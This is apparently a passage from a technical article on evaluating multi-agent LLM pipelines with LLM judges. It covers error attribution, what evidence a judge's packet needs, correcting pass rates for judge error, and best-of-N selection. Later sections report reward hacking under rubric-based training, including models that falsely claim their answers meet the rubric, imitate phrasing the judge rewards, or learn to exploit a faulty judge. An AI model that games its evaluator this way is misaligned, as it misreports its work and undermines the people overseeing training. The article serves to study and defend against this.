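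The evidence that agents rarely adopt each other's errors is weaker. No person has yet checked the labels, and only ten trials in the main comparison used shared messages. When the agents ran on Llama, 2 of 40 outputs produced with shared messages asserted the wrong city. In 40 new trials for each condition, with two Claude models as judges, sharing messages lowered the rate of asserted errors by 0.051 when both judges had to identify the error, and raised it by 0.016 when one judge was enough. The agents' prompts also told them to point out discrepancies, which encourages reporting, although the increase in attributed errors persisted when Rodrigues removed those instructions.

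A rubric can use the same distinction. An agent asserts a figure when it presents the figure as correct or relies on it, for instance in a calculation. It only reports a figure when it attributes it to a source without relying on it. If the agent does both, the judge should treat the figure as asserted. For example, an agent that attributes the €560 million in its flood report to a newspaper but then calculates the 43% from it has asserted the wrong cost. Without this rule, an agent could avoid being penalized for wrong claims by adding "according to one source" to every claim.

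### Who should answer for the error?

If the second-stage agent copies a wrong figure of €560 million from its only note on the sea wall, the report is wrong but the agent has done what it was supposed to do. *Traceability and Accountability in Role-Specialized Multi-Agent LLM Pipelines* (Barrak, 2025) offers a simple rule for such cases. A planner, an executor and a critic answer a multiple-choice question in turn, and when the final answer is wrong, the earliest agent whose error no later agent corrected is responsible. That is the planner if it was wrong and both later agents kept its answer, or the critic if it replaced the executor's corrected answer with a wrong one.

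The rule also lets evaluators measure how often an agent repairs a wrong answer or harms a right one. Claude Sonnet 4 had a repair rate of 10.01% and a harm rate of 0.25% as executor, but 3.04% and 1.90% as critic. The choice of first agent mattered even more. On a set of school and university entrance questions, Gemini 2.5 Pro was wrong 7.35% of the time as planner, while GPT-4o was wrong 40.49% of the time. An operator who compares two second-stage agents should therefore give both the same notes, because otherwise the comparison may mostly reflect differences between the agents that wrote the notes.

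Two papers define the source of a failure differently. *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems* (2026) defines it as the earliest step whose error eventually causes the failure. *Seeing the Whole Elephant* (2026) defines it as the step after which every possible continuation fails. Both definitions identify the same step if the second-stage agent has only the wrong note and no way to check it. If the agent also has the note with the correct cost, the earliest error is still in the first stage, but failure becomes inevitable only when the second-stage agent chooses the wrong figure.

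Yu and colleagues divide the responsibility numerically. They measure how much worse each agent performs than in a normal run, then subtract the decline that they expect from its faulty input:

local decline = total decline − inherited decline

If the quality of the merged report falls by 0.50 and the wrong notes account for 0.42 of that, the second-stage agent's own share is 0.08. A negative result counts as zero. In a test where one agent had been disabled, this method found the faulty agent 77% of the time, compared with 43% for a method that ignored inherited errors. However, a disabled agent is a cruder fault than a misread forecast. The method also needs a normal run for comparison, which an operator may not have for a new question.

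The simplest solution for the flood pipeline is to grade the report separately against the notes and against the facts. For one note on the sea wall, this gives four possible outcomes.

| Cost in the note | Cost in the report | Faithful to the note | True | Origin of the error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| €480m | €480m | Yes | Yes | No error |
| €480m | €560m | No | No | Second stage |
| €560m | €560m | Yes | No | First stage |
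| €560m | €480m | No | Yes | First stage, later repaired |

In the last row, the second-stage agent deserves credit for the repair if it looked up the accounts and cites them. If it changed the number without any evidence, it made a lucky guess, and the same habit will introduce errors into correct notes elsewhere.

Every false statement that reaches the user counts as an error of the whole pipeline, whichever agent introduced it. The second-stage agent should lose points for errors it introduces and for errors it could have caught with the material and tools it had. The operator can assess the first-stage agents by comparing their notes with the pages they read.

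### Writing the rubric

A single criterion such as "the cost figures are accurate" mixes these judgments. The operator could replace it with three:

| What it tests | Example criterion |
|---|---|
| Fidelity | Every cost figure taken from the notes keeps its amount, currency, year and status as a forecast or final cost. |
| Truth | The report does not assert a cost for the sea wall that differs from the final cost in the city's accounts by more than 2%. |
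| Conflict | Where notes on the same project differ by more than 5%, the report gives both figures with their sources and explains which one it uses. |

The judge needs the notes in its packet to check whether the report is faithful to them, and it needs the source pages or a reliable reference answer to check whether the report is true. The fidelity criterion should also allow the report to depart from a note if it cites better evidence, so that the judge doesn't penalize it for correcting the note.

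The criteria need separate totals because, with equal weights, a single total would give the same score to a report that faithfully repeats a false note and one that guesses the truth, although the two need different fixes. The conflict criterion also penalizes hiding a disagreement. A report that chooses €480 million without saying that the sources differ passes on truth but fails on conflict. The 5% threshold means the report doesn't have to discuss every small discrepancy. If the notes contain no conflict, the program should leave the conflict criterion out of the calculation instead of awarding points for it.

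One wrong input can also cause several failures. The wrong cost leads to the wrong percentage and then to the wrong conclusion. Mathematics examiners often give credit for a correct method applied to an earlier wrong answer, and a fidelity rubric can do the same. The 43% follows correctly from the notes, so the second-stage agent should not lose points for the calculation. In the truth total, all three statements count as false because each one misleads the reader.

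Before using such a rubric, the operator should test it on a few reports with known faults. Rodrigues tested the new labels by comparing teams with and without planted errors. The asserted rate differed by 0.120, which confirmed that the labels picked up asserted errors. But 97% of that difference came from the booking agent, which was instructed to state the wrong details, so the test didn't show that the judges would notice another agent adopting them. For the flood rubric, the operator could write one report that adopts the €560 million, one that attributes it to the newspaper, and one that replaces it with €480 million without comment. If the judge gives all three the same verdicts, the criteria or the instructions need rewriting.

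## Does the judge see the evidence it needs?

Many judges see only the user's request, the finished report and the rubric. They have to decide whether a sea wall cost €480 million without the first-stage notes or the pages those notes are based on.

### Judges with and without the sources

Kumar, Pothuneedi and Bandak (2026), in *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot*, had the same judge grade the same outputs with and without the source material to measure how much seeing it matters. In one case, a user wanted to know how much people typically pay to build another storey onto their home. The answering system retrieved three passages and replied that it couldn't determine the cost from them. Without the passages, the judge found nothing wrong in three attempts, because the answer was fluent and suitably cautious. When given the passages, it pointed out that one of them gave a range of $100 to $300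 per square foot.

A more capable judge did not make up for the missing source. Kumar and colleagues compared Gemini 2.5 Flash, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.8. The most expensive of these costs 10 to 17 times as much as the cheapest.

| Test | Measure | Without the source | With the source |
|---|---|---|---|
| RAGTruth, 300 answers written from documents | F1 | 0.185 to 0.217 | 0.336 to 0.476 |
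| LLM-AggreFact, 1,100 claims | Balanced accuracy | 0.565 to 0.587 | 0.775 to 0.795 |

On RAGTruth, the judge had to quote the faulty text and was scored by F1 on how well its quotations overlapped with what human annotators had marked. Claude Opus 4.8 scored 0.217 without the source, lower than the 0.336 that a mid-tier judge scored with it. On LLM-AggreFact, the judge decides whether a document supports a claim. The best judge without the document reached a balanced accuracy of 0.587, not much better than the 0.5 expected from guessing, while the worst judge with the document reached 0.775.

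A judge that lacks the evidence it needs can still catch errors, but it may also reject correct work. On news summaries, a judge without the article flagged 93% of the wrong sentences and 80% of the correct ones. With the article in its packet, it flagged 84% of the wrong sentences and only 31% of the correct ones. The operator of the flood pipeline could easily mistake an uninformed judge for a strict one, since it would fail most of the false cost figures along with most of the true ones.

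The source's effect on how many errors the judge finds is less certain. On RAGTruth, giving the judge the source raised the share of errors found by 26 points when a small language model matched complaints to marked errors, but lowered it by about 3 points when matching relied on overlapping quotations. Neither result in the table depends on the matching method. The benefit also varied with the material. The source raised balanced accuracy only from 0.614 to 0.639 on dialogues, and from 0.689 to 0.700 on summaries of long documents, perhaps because the judge couldn't find the relevant passage.

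Revising an output in response to an uninformed judge's feedback can make it worse. In one test, models revised answers that had to meet requirements such as length and format, and a program checked the results. The answers met 84% of the requirements before revision, 70% after feedback from a judge that saw only the answer, and 87% after an instruction to revise with no feedback. Feedback from a judge that saw the user's request but not the detailed requirements lowered the share by 8 points. The evidence of harm is weaker when the judge lacks a source. Feedback from a judge that saw the question but not the source lowered the share of correct answers by 3.7 points, but an instruction to revise with no feedback lowered it by 3.0.

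### Faults that leave no trace in the output

An agent can also reach a normal-looking result in the wrong way. Mohammadi (2026), in *trajectory-judge*, studied this with a simulated customer-support desk. A scripted agent handles each request correctly, and a program then changes one step so that, for instance, the agent issues a refund without checking that the customer is entitled to it. For four of the six kinds of fault, the reply to the customer stays exactly the same.

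A judge that read only the request and the reply flagged 34% to 76% of these faulty runs, depending on the kind of fault. That looks like partial success, but the judge had received exactly the same text for the faulty run as for the original. Mohammadi therefore subtracts the flags on the originals:

paired discrimination = share of faulty runs flagged − share of their fault-free originals flagged

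The result was zero for the judge that saw only the reply. It was flagging certain kinds of request, whether or not the run contained a fault. When the same model received every step and an instruction to check each one, it flagged all 200 of these faulty runs and none of the 100 fault-free ones.

The judge's instructions mattered as well as the packet. When the judge saw every step but was told to assess only the reply, paired discrimination fell from 1.00 to 0.69. It still caught every refund that was unchecked or for the wrong amount, but it caught only 6 of 50 runs in which the agent repeated an earlier lookup instead of reading the refund policy. A judge told to check the steps did not reliably check the reply either. When the program added a false promise to the reply, such as a cancelled subscription that appears nowhere in the run, this judge caught one of the four wordings every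 time but the other three only once in 42 runs. A judge that has the flood agent's whole trajectory may likewise overlook an unsupported sentence in the report unless a criterion tells it to check the report.

These results come from one small model, Qwen2.5 14B, and from artificial faults. Mohammadi also had that model run the support desk. A rule-based check found faults in 13 of 60 runs, and in all 13 the agent had stopped too early, which usually shows in the reply. The judge that saw only the reply flagged 11 of those 13 runs, along with 18 of the 47 that passed the check. The step-checking judge flagged 6 of the 13 and 4 of the 47, so it had no clear advantage on this model's own mistakes.

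### A packet with blank steps

A judge may not receive every step of an agent's work even when the operator intends to show them all. Xia, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Does the Judge See What the Evaluation Requires?*, examined a pipeline in which judges assess single steps from recorded agent runs. A program called a renderer turns each record into a text packet. Agents often leave the message part of a step empty and put the whole action, such as a search and its terms, in a separate field for tool calls. The renderer copied the messages and tool results but omitted that field, so 53 of the 60 steps being assessed were blank in the packets.

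The pipeline's own checks did not reveal the problem. Every packet matched its recorded hash, a short fingerprint computed from a file's contents. But a matching hash shows only that a file hasn't changed since the hash was recorded, and these packets had lacked the calls from the start. Two checking programs also reported that the packets met all ten of their requirements.

Xia and colleagues propose four obligations for any software that prepares a judge's input, each with a test that doesn't require calling the judge. To test the last two, they replaced the judge with a small program that records what it reads.

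| Obligation | What went wrong | Test |
|---|---|---|
| Required content survives rendering | The packets omitted every tool call | Render a step that consists only of a tool call, and compare the packet with the original record |
| Each checker covers its stated requirements | Both checkers accepted a tool result that no call had produced | Break each requirement on purpose and see whether the checker reports it |
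| A failed check stops later use | The stand-in judge read a packet from a failed build | Make a check fail, then run the next stage |
| The judge reads exactly what the last check covered | The stand-in judge read a packet that had changed after the check | Change a file after it passes, then run the next stage |

The two checkers were written separately but from the same plan, so they weren't fully independent. Both checked that every tool call had a result, but not that every result had a call. Agreement between them couldn't expose this shared error, just as agreement among a panel of judges can't expose a misreading they all share. One checker also compared a hash of a text with another hash of the same text in memory, a test that can never fail.

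### How the judges treated blank steps

Xia and colleagues then restored the missing calls and compared the judges' flags. They had chosen two steps from each of 30 trajectories, one that human annotators had labelled an error and an earlier one labelled correct. Each judge assessed every packet twice, and a flag counted only if the judge reported an error both times. The table shows the number of flags when the packet ended at the step being assessed.

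| Judge | Flags on 30 error steps, calls missing → restored | Flags on 30 correct steps, calls missing → restored |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 2 → 20 | 0 → 2 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 8 → 21 | 7 → 9 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 22 → 19 | 15 → 9 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 22 → 20 | 23 → 7 |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 21 → 19 | 17 → 7 |

When a step was blank, Claude Opus 5 usually answered that it could not decide, while the GPT and Qwen judges usually flagged an error. The three GPT and Qwen judges seemed to do slightly better on error steps when the calls were missing. Only their flags on correct steps showed that they were guessing, and GPT-5.6 Luna flagged more correct steps than wrong ones. An operator who tests a judge only on known errors could therefore miss a broken packet.

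The omission also distorted the result that the pipeline was supposed to produce, which was whether a judge finds more errors when it can see what happened after a step. Xia and colleagues calculated this as the increase in flags on error steps minus the increase on correct steps. For Claude Opus 5, the original packets gave:

(17 − 2) − (2 − 0) = 13

With the calls restored, the result was:

(22 − 20) − (2 − 2) = 2

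The original figure overstates how much later events help the judge. Of its 17 flags in the longer packets, 14 were on steps that had been blank and that it had declined to decide on in the shorter packets. The pipeline counted those refusals as "no error". The other four judges gave results between −1 and 5 with the original packets, so the same software fault produced a large false effect with one judge and little or none with the others. The models alone may not explain this difference, because the judges' prompts, settings and way of receiving the packet also differed.

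Autorubric's default treatment of "cannot assess" could hide a similar fault. If the packet builder lost the flood report's footnotes, a cautious judge would answer "cannot assess" on sourcing, and the score might even rise. The operator would notice the fault only by counting the "cannot assess" answers.

### Stopping a bad packet

Xia and colleagues added three controls one at a time and tested them on 19 faults they had constructed. Stopping the pipeline whenever a step or check failed blocked 11 of the faults. Checking the files again just before use blocked four more, including packets altered after the previous check. Requiring every tool result to match a call blocked another three. The only fault not blocked was an out-of-date script that never ran. Without the controls, 14 of the 18 blocked faults led the stand-in judge to read an altered or outdated packet.

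Another operator can't expect to match the detection rate of 18 out of 19. The study covers one pipeline, with 30 trajectories from 22 different requests, and the researchers chose that pipeline after finding the omission. They wrote the faults with knowledge of the code and developed the controls on the same data. The controls would also have missed a change of line endings that the researchers found separately. The study doesn't estimate how many other pipelines have similar faults, but it shows that a faulty pipeline can pass every check its developers wrote. Most of the controls are ordinary software practice and cost almost nothing compared with the judge's calls.

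### Judges that gather evidence themselves

Sometimes the evidence is too large for a packet. *OSWorld-Pro* (2026), a benchmark for agents that operate a desktop computer, sends the judge a whole trajectory in one request, which can mean hundreds of screenshots and 500 megabytes of data. This worked only with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 models. In other cases the evidence isn't in the trajectory, for instance when an agent claims to have saved a file but nobody recorded its contents.

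A judge with tools can gather evidence itself. You et al. describe this as a loop in which the judge reads the output, chooses a check, receives the result, and then either checks further or gives a verdict. Some judges follow a fixed sequence of checks, while others choose each check based on the last result. A judge of the flood report might start with the sentence that gives the sea wall's cost as €560 million. It opens the cited article, sees that the figure was a forecast, searches for the city's accounts, finds a cost of €480 million there, and marks the truth criterion as unmet.

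*AJ-Bench* (Shi, Wang and colleagues, 2026) measured the benefit of letting the judge gather evidence itself, using 155 tasks and 516 trajectories covering web research, files and databases, and office software. For the tasks on files, databases and office software, a program first repeats the agent's recorded actions to recreate the system's final state. The judge can then open the spreadsheet or query the database before it decides whether the agent succeeded.

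| Judge | F1 from reading the trajectory | F1 with tools |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 59.0 | 72.4 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 64.5 | 77.3 |

Tools added about 13 points for both models. The gain was largest for presentation files (31 points for GPT-5 mini and 25 for DeepSeek) and smallest for databases (2 and 6 points). A judge that called every trajectory a success would score about 67 on a set where half succeeded, so reading alone was of little use here, and reading with tools was moderately better than a crude guess.

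Shi and colleagues also say that their judges with tools consistently beat the strongest models without them. Their results support this for DeepSeek but not for GPT-5 mini, which scored lower with tools than the 75.1 Gemini 3 Pro Preview scored from reading alone. More reasoning did not reliably help, since GPT-5 mini scored 76.0 at its medium reasoning setting and 73.8 at its high one. More rounds of tool use did help, with most of the gain coming in the first few.

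Ordinary code can do even better when the correct final state is exactly defined. In *OpenComputer* (2026), a program that read the application's state agreed with people on 113 of 120 tasks, while a language-model judge that could retrieve screenshots agreed on 95. Many of the important mistakes were tiny on the screen, such as two values typed into one spreadsheet cell instead of separate cells. This is a reason to let code check the sums in the flood report and give the judge the results.

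Tools don't help with every kind of judgment. You et al. compared published and reproduced scores on tests where the judge chooses the better of two fixed answers, and found no general advantage for judges that run extra checks. On one of these tests, JudgeBench, the best judge with extra checks scored 66.7, and the best reasoning model without them scored 67.7. These results probably differ from AJ-Bench's because a pair of fixed answers often contains most of what the judge needs, while a trajectory may leave out the decisive fact.

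Tools also introduce new errors. The judge can check the wrong claim, find a poor source or misread a result, and its verdict may still look well supported. In AJ-Bench's web tasks, pages were often so long that a model summarised them before the judge saw them, so the judge could miss the same details as a second-stage agent.

### What the extra evidence costs

Shi and colleagues could afford to test only a few models with tools, and each office task needed its own rented computer. The text also adds up quickly, because the judge normally rereads everything it has collected each time it chooses another check. If the packet has P tokens, each result adds r tokens and the judge takes k turns, it reads this many in total:

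kP + r × k(k − 1)/2

With a packet of 15,000 tokens, results of 2,000 tokens and ten turns, the total is 240,000 tokens, 16 times as many as for a single reading. Discounts for repeated text reduce the price but not the waiting time, because each check may depend on the one before.

The flood operator doesn't have to give the judge tools for all twenty criteria. A judge can decide from the report alone whether it covers every listed city. Tools are more useful for checking whether claims are true, especially figures whose supporting passage isn't already in the packet.

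### The packet for the flood report

| Item | What the judge needs it for |
|---|---|
| The user's request and all instructions to the second-stage agent | Coverage, length, format and other requirements |
| The criterion, with its thresholds | What counts as a failure, such as a cost more than 2% from the final one |
| The complete report, with tables, footnotes and link addresses | Every criterion |
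| The forty notes, each with a number and its source | Fidelity, and conflicts between notes |
| Passages from the pages, as the first-stage agents saw them | Whether the evidence supports the notes and citations |
| The city's accounts or another independent source | Truth, when the original page may itself be wrong |
| The second-stage agent's tool calls and their results | Whether it looked up a corrected figure or guessed it |
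| Results of deterministic checks | Whether cited pages exist and percentages follow from their figures |

Each call to the judge needs only the items relevant to its criterion. For example, if a call about fidelity also includes the accounts, the judge might penalise an agent for faithfully repeating a wrong note. The judge never needs the name of the model that wrote the report, and including it could only influence the grade.

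The judge needs the right source passages. When Kumar and colleagues gave a judge a document that belonged to another question, it made 20.9 false complaints per correct answer, compared with 12.4 when it had no document and 7.5 when it had the right one. Adding ten irrelevant documents to the right one did much less harm and lowered recall by at most 5 points. Attaching the wrong city's page to the judge's packet is therefore worse than attaching nothing, while the main drawback of attaching a few extra pages is the added expense.

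The judge may not need whole pages. Given only the three source sentences closest to each claim, about 11% of the text, it kept 98% of the recall it had with the full source, but false complaints rose from 3.36 to 3.73 per correct answer. Numbering the sentences of the full source and requiring a citation for each complaint reduced false complaints to 2.88 per correct answer. These figures come from single runs with one judge on 166 answers. Selecting sentences is also risky, because if the packet includes the sentence with the €560 million but not the one that calls it a forecast, the judge will confirm the error. The operator should include the text around each passage and let the judge open the full page when it finds no support.

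A reference answer can replace a source for some criteria. On questions with one correct answer, a judge reached a balanced accuracy of 0.919 with the reference and 0.852 with the source material. On news summaries, adding a good human summary to the article lowered balanced accuracy from 0.769 to 0.618, because the judge began rejecting true sentences that were missing from the human summary. The flood packet can therefore give €480 million as the reference for the wall's final cost, but it shouldn't include an example of a good report for comparison.

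Some items will be missing from the packet. A note may have lost its source, or a page may have changed since the agent read it, so the first-stage agents should save copies of the pages they read. The packet should list what is missing so that the judge can answer "cannot assess" instead of blaming the second-stage agent for the gap. The operator should also mark which items are untrusted text, since every added page or tool result gives someone outside the pipeline another way to influence the judge.

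## What do judge errors do to averages, selection and training?

A judge with a complete packet still gets some verdicts wrong, even when nobody has tried to influence it. The harm depends on how the operator uses the verdicts. An operator who has measured the judge's errors can often correct an average over thousands of reports. Choosing the best of many reports, or training a model on the scores, is riskier because both favour outputs that the judge overrates.

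### How errors change a pass rate

Suppose experts would pass 60% of the flood pipeline's reports. The judge passes 90% of the good reports and fails 80% of the bad ones. Let θ be the true pass rate, q₁ the share of good reports that the judge recognises as good, and q₀ the share of bad reports that it recognises as bad. The observed pass rate p is then:

p = θq₁ + (1 − θ)(1 − q₀)

The first term counts good reports that pass, and the second counts bad reports that pass by mistake. The operator now tries a better second-stage agent with a true pass rate of 70%. The two observed rates are:

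0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.2 = 0.62

0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.69

The judge's errors multiply every gap between two agents by q₁ + q₀ − 1, which equals twice the balanced accuracy minus one. The factor is 0.7 here, so an improvement of ten points appears as seven. Even with a balanced accuracy of 94.7%, the best result for research reports in RuVerBench, a ten-point gap would appear as about nine. Grading more reports reduces the random error in the observed gap but doesn't correct this shrinkage.

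The errors also pull scores away from both ends of the scale. In this example, an agent that wrote only bad reports would score 20%, and one that wrote only good reports would score 90%. The judge therefore overrates any agent whose true pass rate is below two-thirds and underrates any agent above it.

Rearranging the formula recovers the true rate:

θ = (p + q₀ − 1) / (q₁ + q₀ − 1)

For the two agents, this gives (0.62 − 0.2) / 0.7 = 0.60 and (0.69 − 0.2) / 0.7 = 0.70. Rogan and Gladen published the correction in 1978 to estimate how common a disease is from the results of an imperfect test. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) recommends it for language-model judges.

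### What the correction costs

The operator doesn't know q₁ and q₀ in advance and has to estimate them by having people grade a sample of reports that the judge has also graded. The sample is small, so it adds uncertainty of its own. If the judge grades n reports, and people find m₁ good and m₀ bad ones in the sample, the variance of the corrected rate is approximately:

[p(1 − p)/n + (1 − θ)²q₀(1 − q₀)/m₀ + θ²q₁(1 − q₁)/m₁] / (q₁ + q₀ − 1)²

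Suppose the judge grades 10,000 reports by the first agent, and people grade 200, of which 120 are good and 80 bad. Without the correction, the 95% interval for the pass rate runs from 61% to 63%, which misses the true value of 60%. With the correction, the interval runs from about 53% to 67%. Narrowing it to five points on either side would take about 400 human labels.

In this example, the operator could ignore the judge, because a pass rate calculated directly from 200 human grades would have an interval of 6.8 points on either side, against 6.9 for the corrected one. Lee and colleagues calculated that a judge equally accurate on good and bad outputs must be right at least 85% of the time to improve on the same number of human grades alone. At 85%, it does so only when the true pass rate is near 50%. A judge that is right 95% of the time does so for any pass rate between about 6% and 94%.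 None of the seven judges they tested on Chatbot Arena, where users vote for the better of two chatbot answers, was accurate enough, but GPT-4.1-mini was accurate enough on an easier benchmark.

The judge is more useful when the operator can reuse the labelled sample. If the judge's error rates are the same for both flood agents, one sample of 200 is enough to correct both pass rates, and most of the sample's uncertainty cancels out of the difference. The interval around the ten-point gap is then about 2.4 points on either side. With a separate sample of 200 for each agent, it is about 9.7 points on either side, and the gap is barely distinguishable from zero.

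### When the error rates differ

Correcting two agents' pass rates with error rates measured on only one of them assumes that the judge makes errors at the same rates for both, which is often false. Suppose both agents have a true pass rate of 60%, and the judge passes 90% of each agent's good reports. The second agent writes more smoothly, and the judge passes 35% of its bad reports, compared with 20% of the first agent's. The observed pass rates are then 62% and 68%. If the operator corrects both with the first agent's error rates, they become 60% and 68.6%. The correction increases the gap from 6 to 8.6 percentage points, even though the true pass rates are equal.

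*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) reports a worse case with real data. Gemma 3 12B's accuracy on biology questions was 4.8 percentage points higher than Qwen 2.5 7B's. The judge, Mistral Large, graded Qwen's answers far more accurately than Gemma's.

| Method | Gemma's estimated lead, in points | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Raw verdicts | −12.7 | −17.3 to −7.9 |
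| Correction with shared error rates | −33.0 | −49.3 to −19.4 |
| Correction with separate error rates | −0.2 | −63.5 to 52.8 |
| PPI++ | 14.9 | 5.9 to 23.7 |

The shared correction gave the wrong winner with great confidence, and the separate one was too imprecise to be of any use. PPI++, the only method in the table to pick the right winner, overstated the lead. It starts from the human grades for one agent and adjusts them:

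estimate = human pass rate in the sample + λ × (judge's pass rate on all outputs − judge's pass rate in the sample)

λ shrinks when the judge is poor, so the estimate relies more on the human grades instead of magnifying the judge's errors. The method needs a labelled sample from every agent, and it can mislead if the sample has an unusual share of good outputs. The 1978 correction avoids the second problem. For the flood pipeline, labelling a random sample of each agent's reports would satisfy both conditions.

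Fiedler recommends measuring q₁ + q₀ − 1 for each agent and reporting the difference between agents with an interval. A clear difference rules out a shared correction, but finding no clear difference doesn't prove that a shared correction is safe. On mathematics questions, the judge's error rates did not clearly differ between the two models, yet the shared correction put Gemma 8.9 points behind when the models were practically equal.

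Replacing the judge changes the error rates too. If a stricter version passes 85% of good reports and only 5% of bad ones, the observed pass rate of an unchanged agent falls from 69% to 61%, although its true pass rate is still 70%. Correcting the 61% with the old error rates gives 58.6%, which is even further from the true rate. The operator can avoid this mistake by measuring the new judge's error rates on reports that people have already graded, which requires no new human work.

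### Gates and false alarms

A gate acts on each verdict separately, so no later correction can undo a wrong one. Suppose 5% of 10,000 reports are defective, and the judge catches 80% of the defective reports but wrongly flags 10% of the good ones.

| | Flagged | Let through | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defective | 400 | 100 | 500 |
| Good | 950 | 8,550 | 9,500 |
| Total | 1,350 | 8,650 | 10,000 |

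The gate cuts the share of defective reports that reach users from 5% to about 1.2%. But 70% of its flags are false alarms, because good reports are much more common than defective ones. If the agents improve until only 1% of reports are defective, the same judge flags 1,070 reports, of which only 80 are defective. Reviewers who see about 13 flagged reports for each defective one may start to approve them without checking carefully.

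Adding a second judge can reduce either false alarms or missed defects, but it increases the other. If both judges have the same error rates and their errors are independent, flagging only the reports that both reject results in 95 false alarms and 180 missed defects. Flagging every report that either judge rejects results in 1,805 false alarms and 20 missed defects.

Small judging errors accumulate when a rubric has many criteria. Suppose a report passes only if the judge marks all twenty criteria as met, and the judge recognises each met criterion 95% of the time, independently of the others. A flawless report then has a 36% chance of passing (0.95²⁰). If the threshold is sixteen criteria, nearly every flawless report passes, but so can a report that fails four criteria, even if one of them prohibits invented figures. The operator could require the few criteria that matter most and set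 a threshold for the rest.

### Picking the best of many

Generating several reports and delivering the one with the highest score improves quality only if the judge can tell which reports on the same question are better. Ordinary measures of agreement can hide a judge's failure to do this. In *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail*, Landesberg (2026) tested GPT-5 as a judge on 5,000 prompts with four answers each. Its scores had a correlation of 0.47 with the reference scores over all answers, but when it chose the best of four, it captured only 21.0% of the improvement that perfect choices would have brought over random ones.

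Most of the agreement came from differences between prompts. Some requests are easy and get four good answers, while others get four poor ones. A judge can reach a respectable correlation by scoring the good sets higher than the poor ones, even if it can't identify the best answer in each set. Within a single prompt, the correlation was only 0.27. The judge also scored the two answers equally in about two-thirds of the comparisons. Rubric scores can tie just as easily, since twenty equally weighted yes/no criteria allow only 21 totals.

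Direct comparison broke most of the ties. On 7,000 pairs of answers, asking GPT-5 which was better raised the share of the possible improvement achieved from 21.1% to 61.2%. Some pairs included a deliberately bad answer, which made the choice easier. The benefit was less consistent when the judge had to choose among four answers. The experiment measured agreement with the reference scores that came with the dataset, not with new human grades.

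Selection also makes the winner look better than it is. A report usually comes first partly because it is good and partly because the judge overrated it. If quality and the judge's errors follow bell curves of the same width, half of the winner's expected lead in score over the average report is due to error. Grading the winner a second time reveals only the random part of that error.

Rare systematic errors become more dangerous as the number of candidates grows. Suppose one flood report in a hundred is bad but has a feature that earns it full marks, such as a long table of sources that don't support the text. The chance that at least one of n candidates is such a report is:

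1 − 0.99ⁿ

If 1% of reports are bad but fool the judge, the chance that at least one is among the candidates is 4% for 4 candidates, 15% for 16 and 63% for 100. If the judge always picks such a report, an operator who generates a hundred candidates will deliver a bad one most of the time. An accuracy check on a hundred random reports would contain only one such case on average, so the judge would still appear highly accurate. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, reports that improvement followed by decline is inevitable for a broad class of methods that select the best of many outputs.

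Repeatedly revising an agent and keeping the versions with the best scores has the same weakness. In *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026), an automatic loop of this kind raised a judge's score from 23.1% to 80.0% by imitating phrasing that the judge rewarded, without a matching gain in precision. The developers also tuned a code-quality judge for six rounds against 54 expert-graded repositories, but the tuning fitted a subset of ten cases instead of human judgment in general.

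### Verdicts as training rewards

Training repeats this selection thousands of times and changes the model after each round. In GRPO, a common method, the model writes several answers to each prompt, often eight, and learns to favour those that score above the group's average. A judge that adds the same amount to every score does no harm, because the differences between answers stay the same. In *CogEvol* (2026), which trains models to build interactive lessons, the reward averaged 0.54 on pages that people rated at 0.25 on the same scale. The reward may still be useful despite this gap, because training depends on which page scores higher.

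Leniency becomes a problem when scores reach the maximum. In one training run in *OPD Before RL* (2026), the judge gave all eight answers full marks on 41.2% of prompts, so the rubric could no longer distinguish between them. The model had also begun to claim that its answers met the rubric when the requested explanation was missing, and the judge sometimes gave such answers high scores.

*Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) models the judge's score as a sum:

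score = true quality + bias + noise

Noise slows training but tends to average out over many answers. Bias rewards the same feature every time. If the model exploits that bias, its score can rise while true quality stays flat or falls, which is called reward hacking. A model can only learn to exploit a bias that its own answers sometimes trigger. In *Which Loopholes Get Found?* (2026), a model began to exploit a deliberately faulty judge at step 150 of training, after the judge had accepted about 300 faulty answers. In another control run, the model produced only 5 answers of the relevant kind in 76,800 attempts and never began to exploit the judge.

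### Research plans that experts preferred

Training with rubric rewards can produce improvements that people recognise. Goel, Hazra and colleagues (2025), in *Training AI Co-Scientists Using Rubric Rewards*, trained Qwen3-30B to write research plans. Other models extracted research goals from published papers and, for each goal, ten criteria for a good plan. The judge was a frozen copy of Qwen3-30B from before this training. It saw the criteria, but the model being trained did not. Plans longer than 750 words were penalised because plans had kept getting longer in early runs.

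Twenty-five machine-learning experts then spent 225 hours comparing plans for 100 goals, with three experts for each goal. They preferred the trained model's plan in 70.0% of comparisons and gave it an average score of 7.89 out of 10, against 7.31 for the untrained model. But the trained model won only 43.7% of comparisons on clarity about how to carry out the plan, and 36.4% on feasibility. Scores for cost and effort efficiency had risen steadily under the judge used in training but fallen under Claude Sonnet 4, which was not used to compute the reward.

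The graders also differed widely in strictness. Small models passed criteria too readily, so Goel and colleagues instructed the training judge to list a plan's weaknesses before grading it. The experts were lenient too, and marked 73.8% of criteria as met even in the untrained model's plans. Claude Sonnet 4 marked only 24.1% as met in summaries of what the published papers had done. Strictness explains only part of that gap, because the experts and Claude graded different plans and the summaries were vague. A jury of three leading models followed the experts' guidelines, but its majority verdict agreed with the experts' consensus at a kappa of only 0.297.

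The overall score from the training judge rose throughout training, but Claude's score stopped rising with it after about step 120. Later plans contained more superfluous detail, which may have misled the training judge. Goel and colleagues chose the version from step 100 for the human study, so the experts' preference applies only to a version from before the scores diverged.

Human graders can also confirm an improvement but find it smaller than model judges do. In *Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training* (2026), a majority of model judges preferred the trained model in 63.3% of comparisons. A majority of human graders, who were not experts, preferred it in 50.7%, and they declared more ties.

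### Where the scores part

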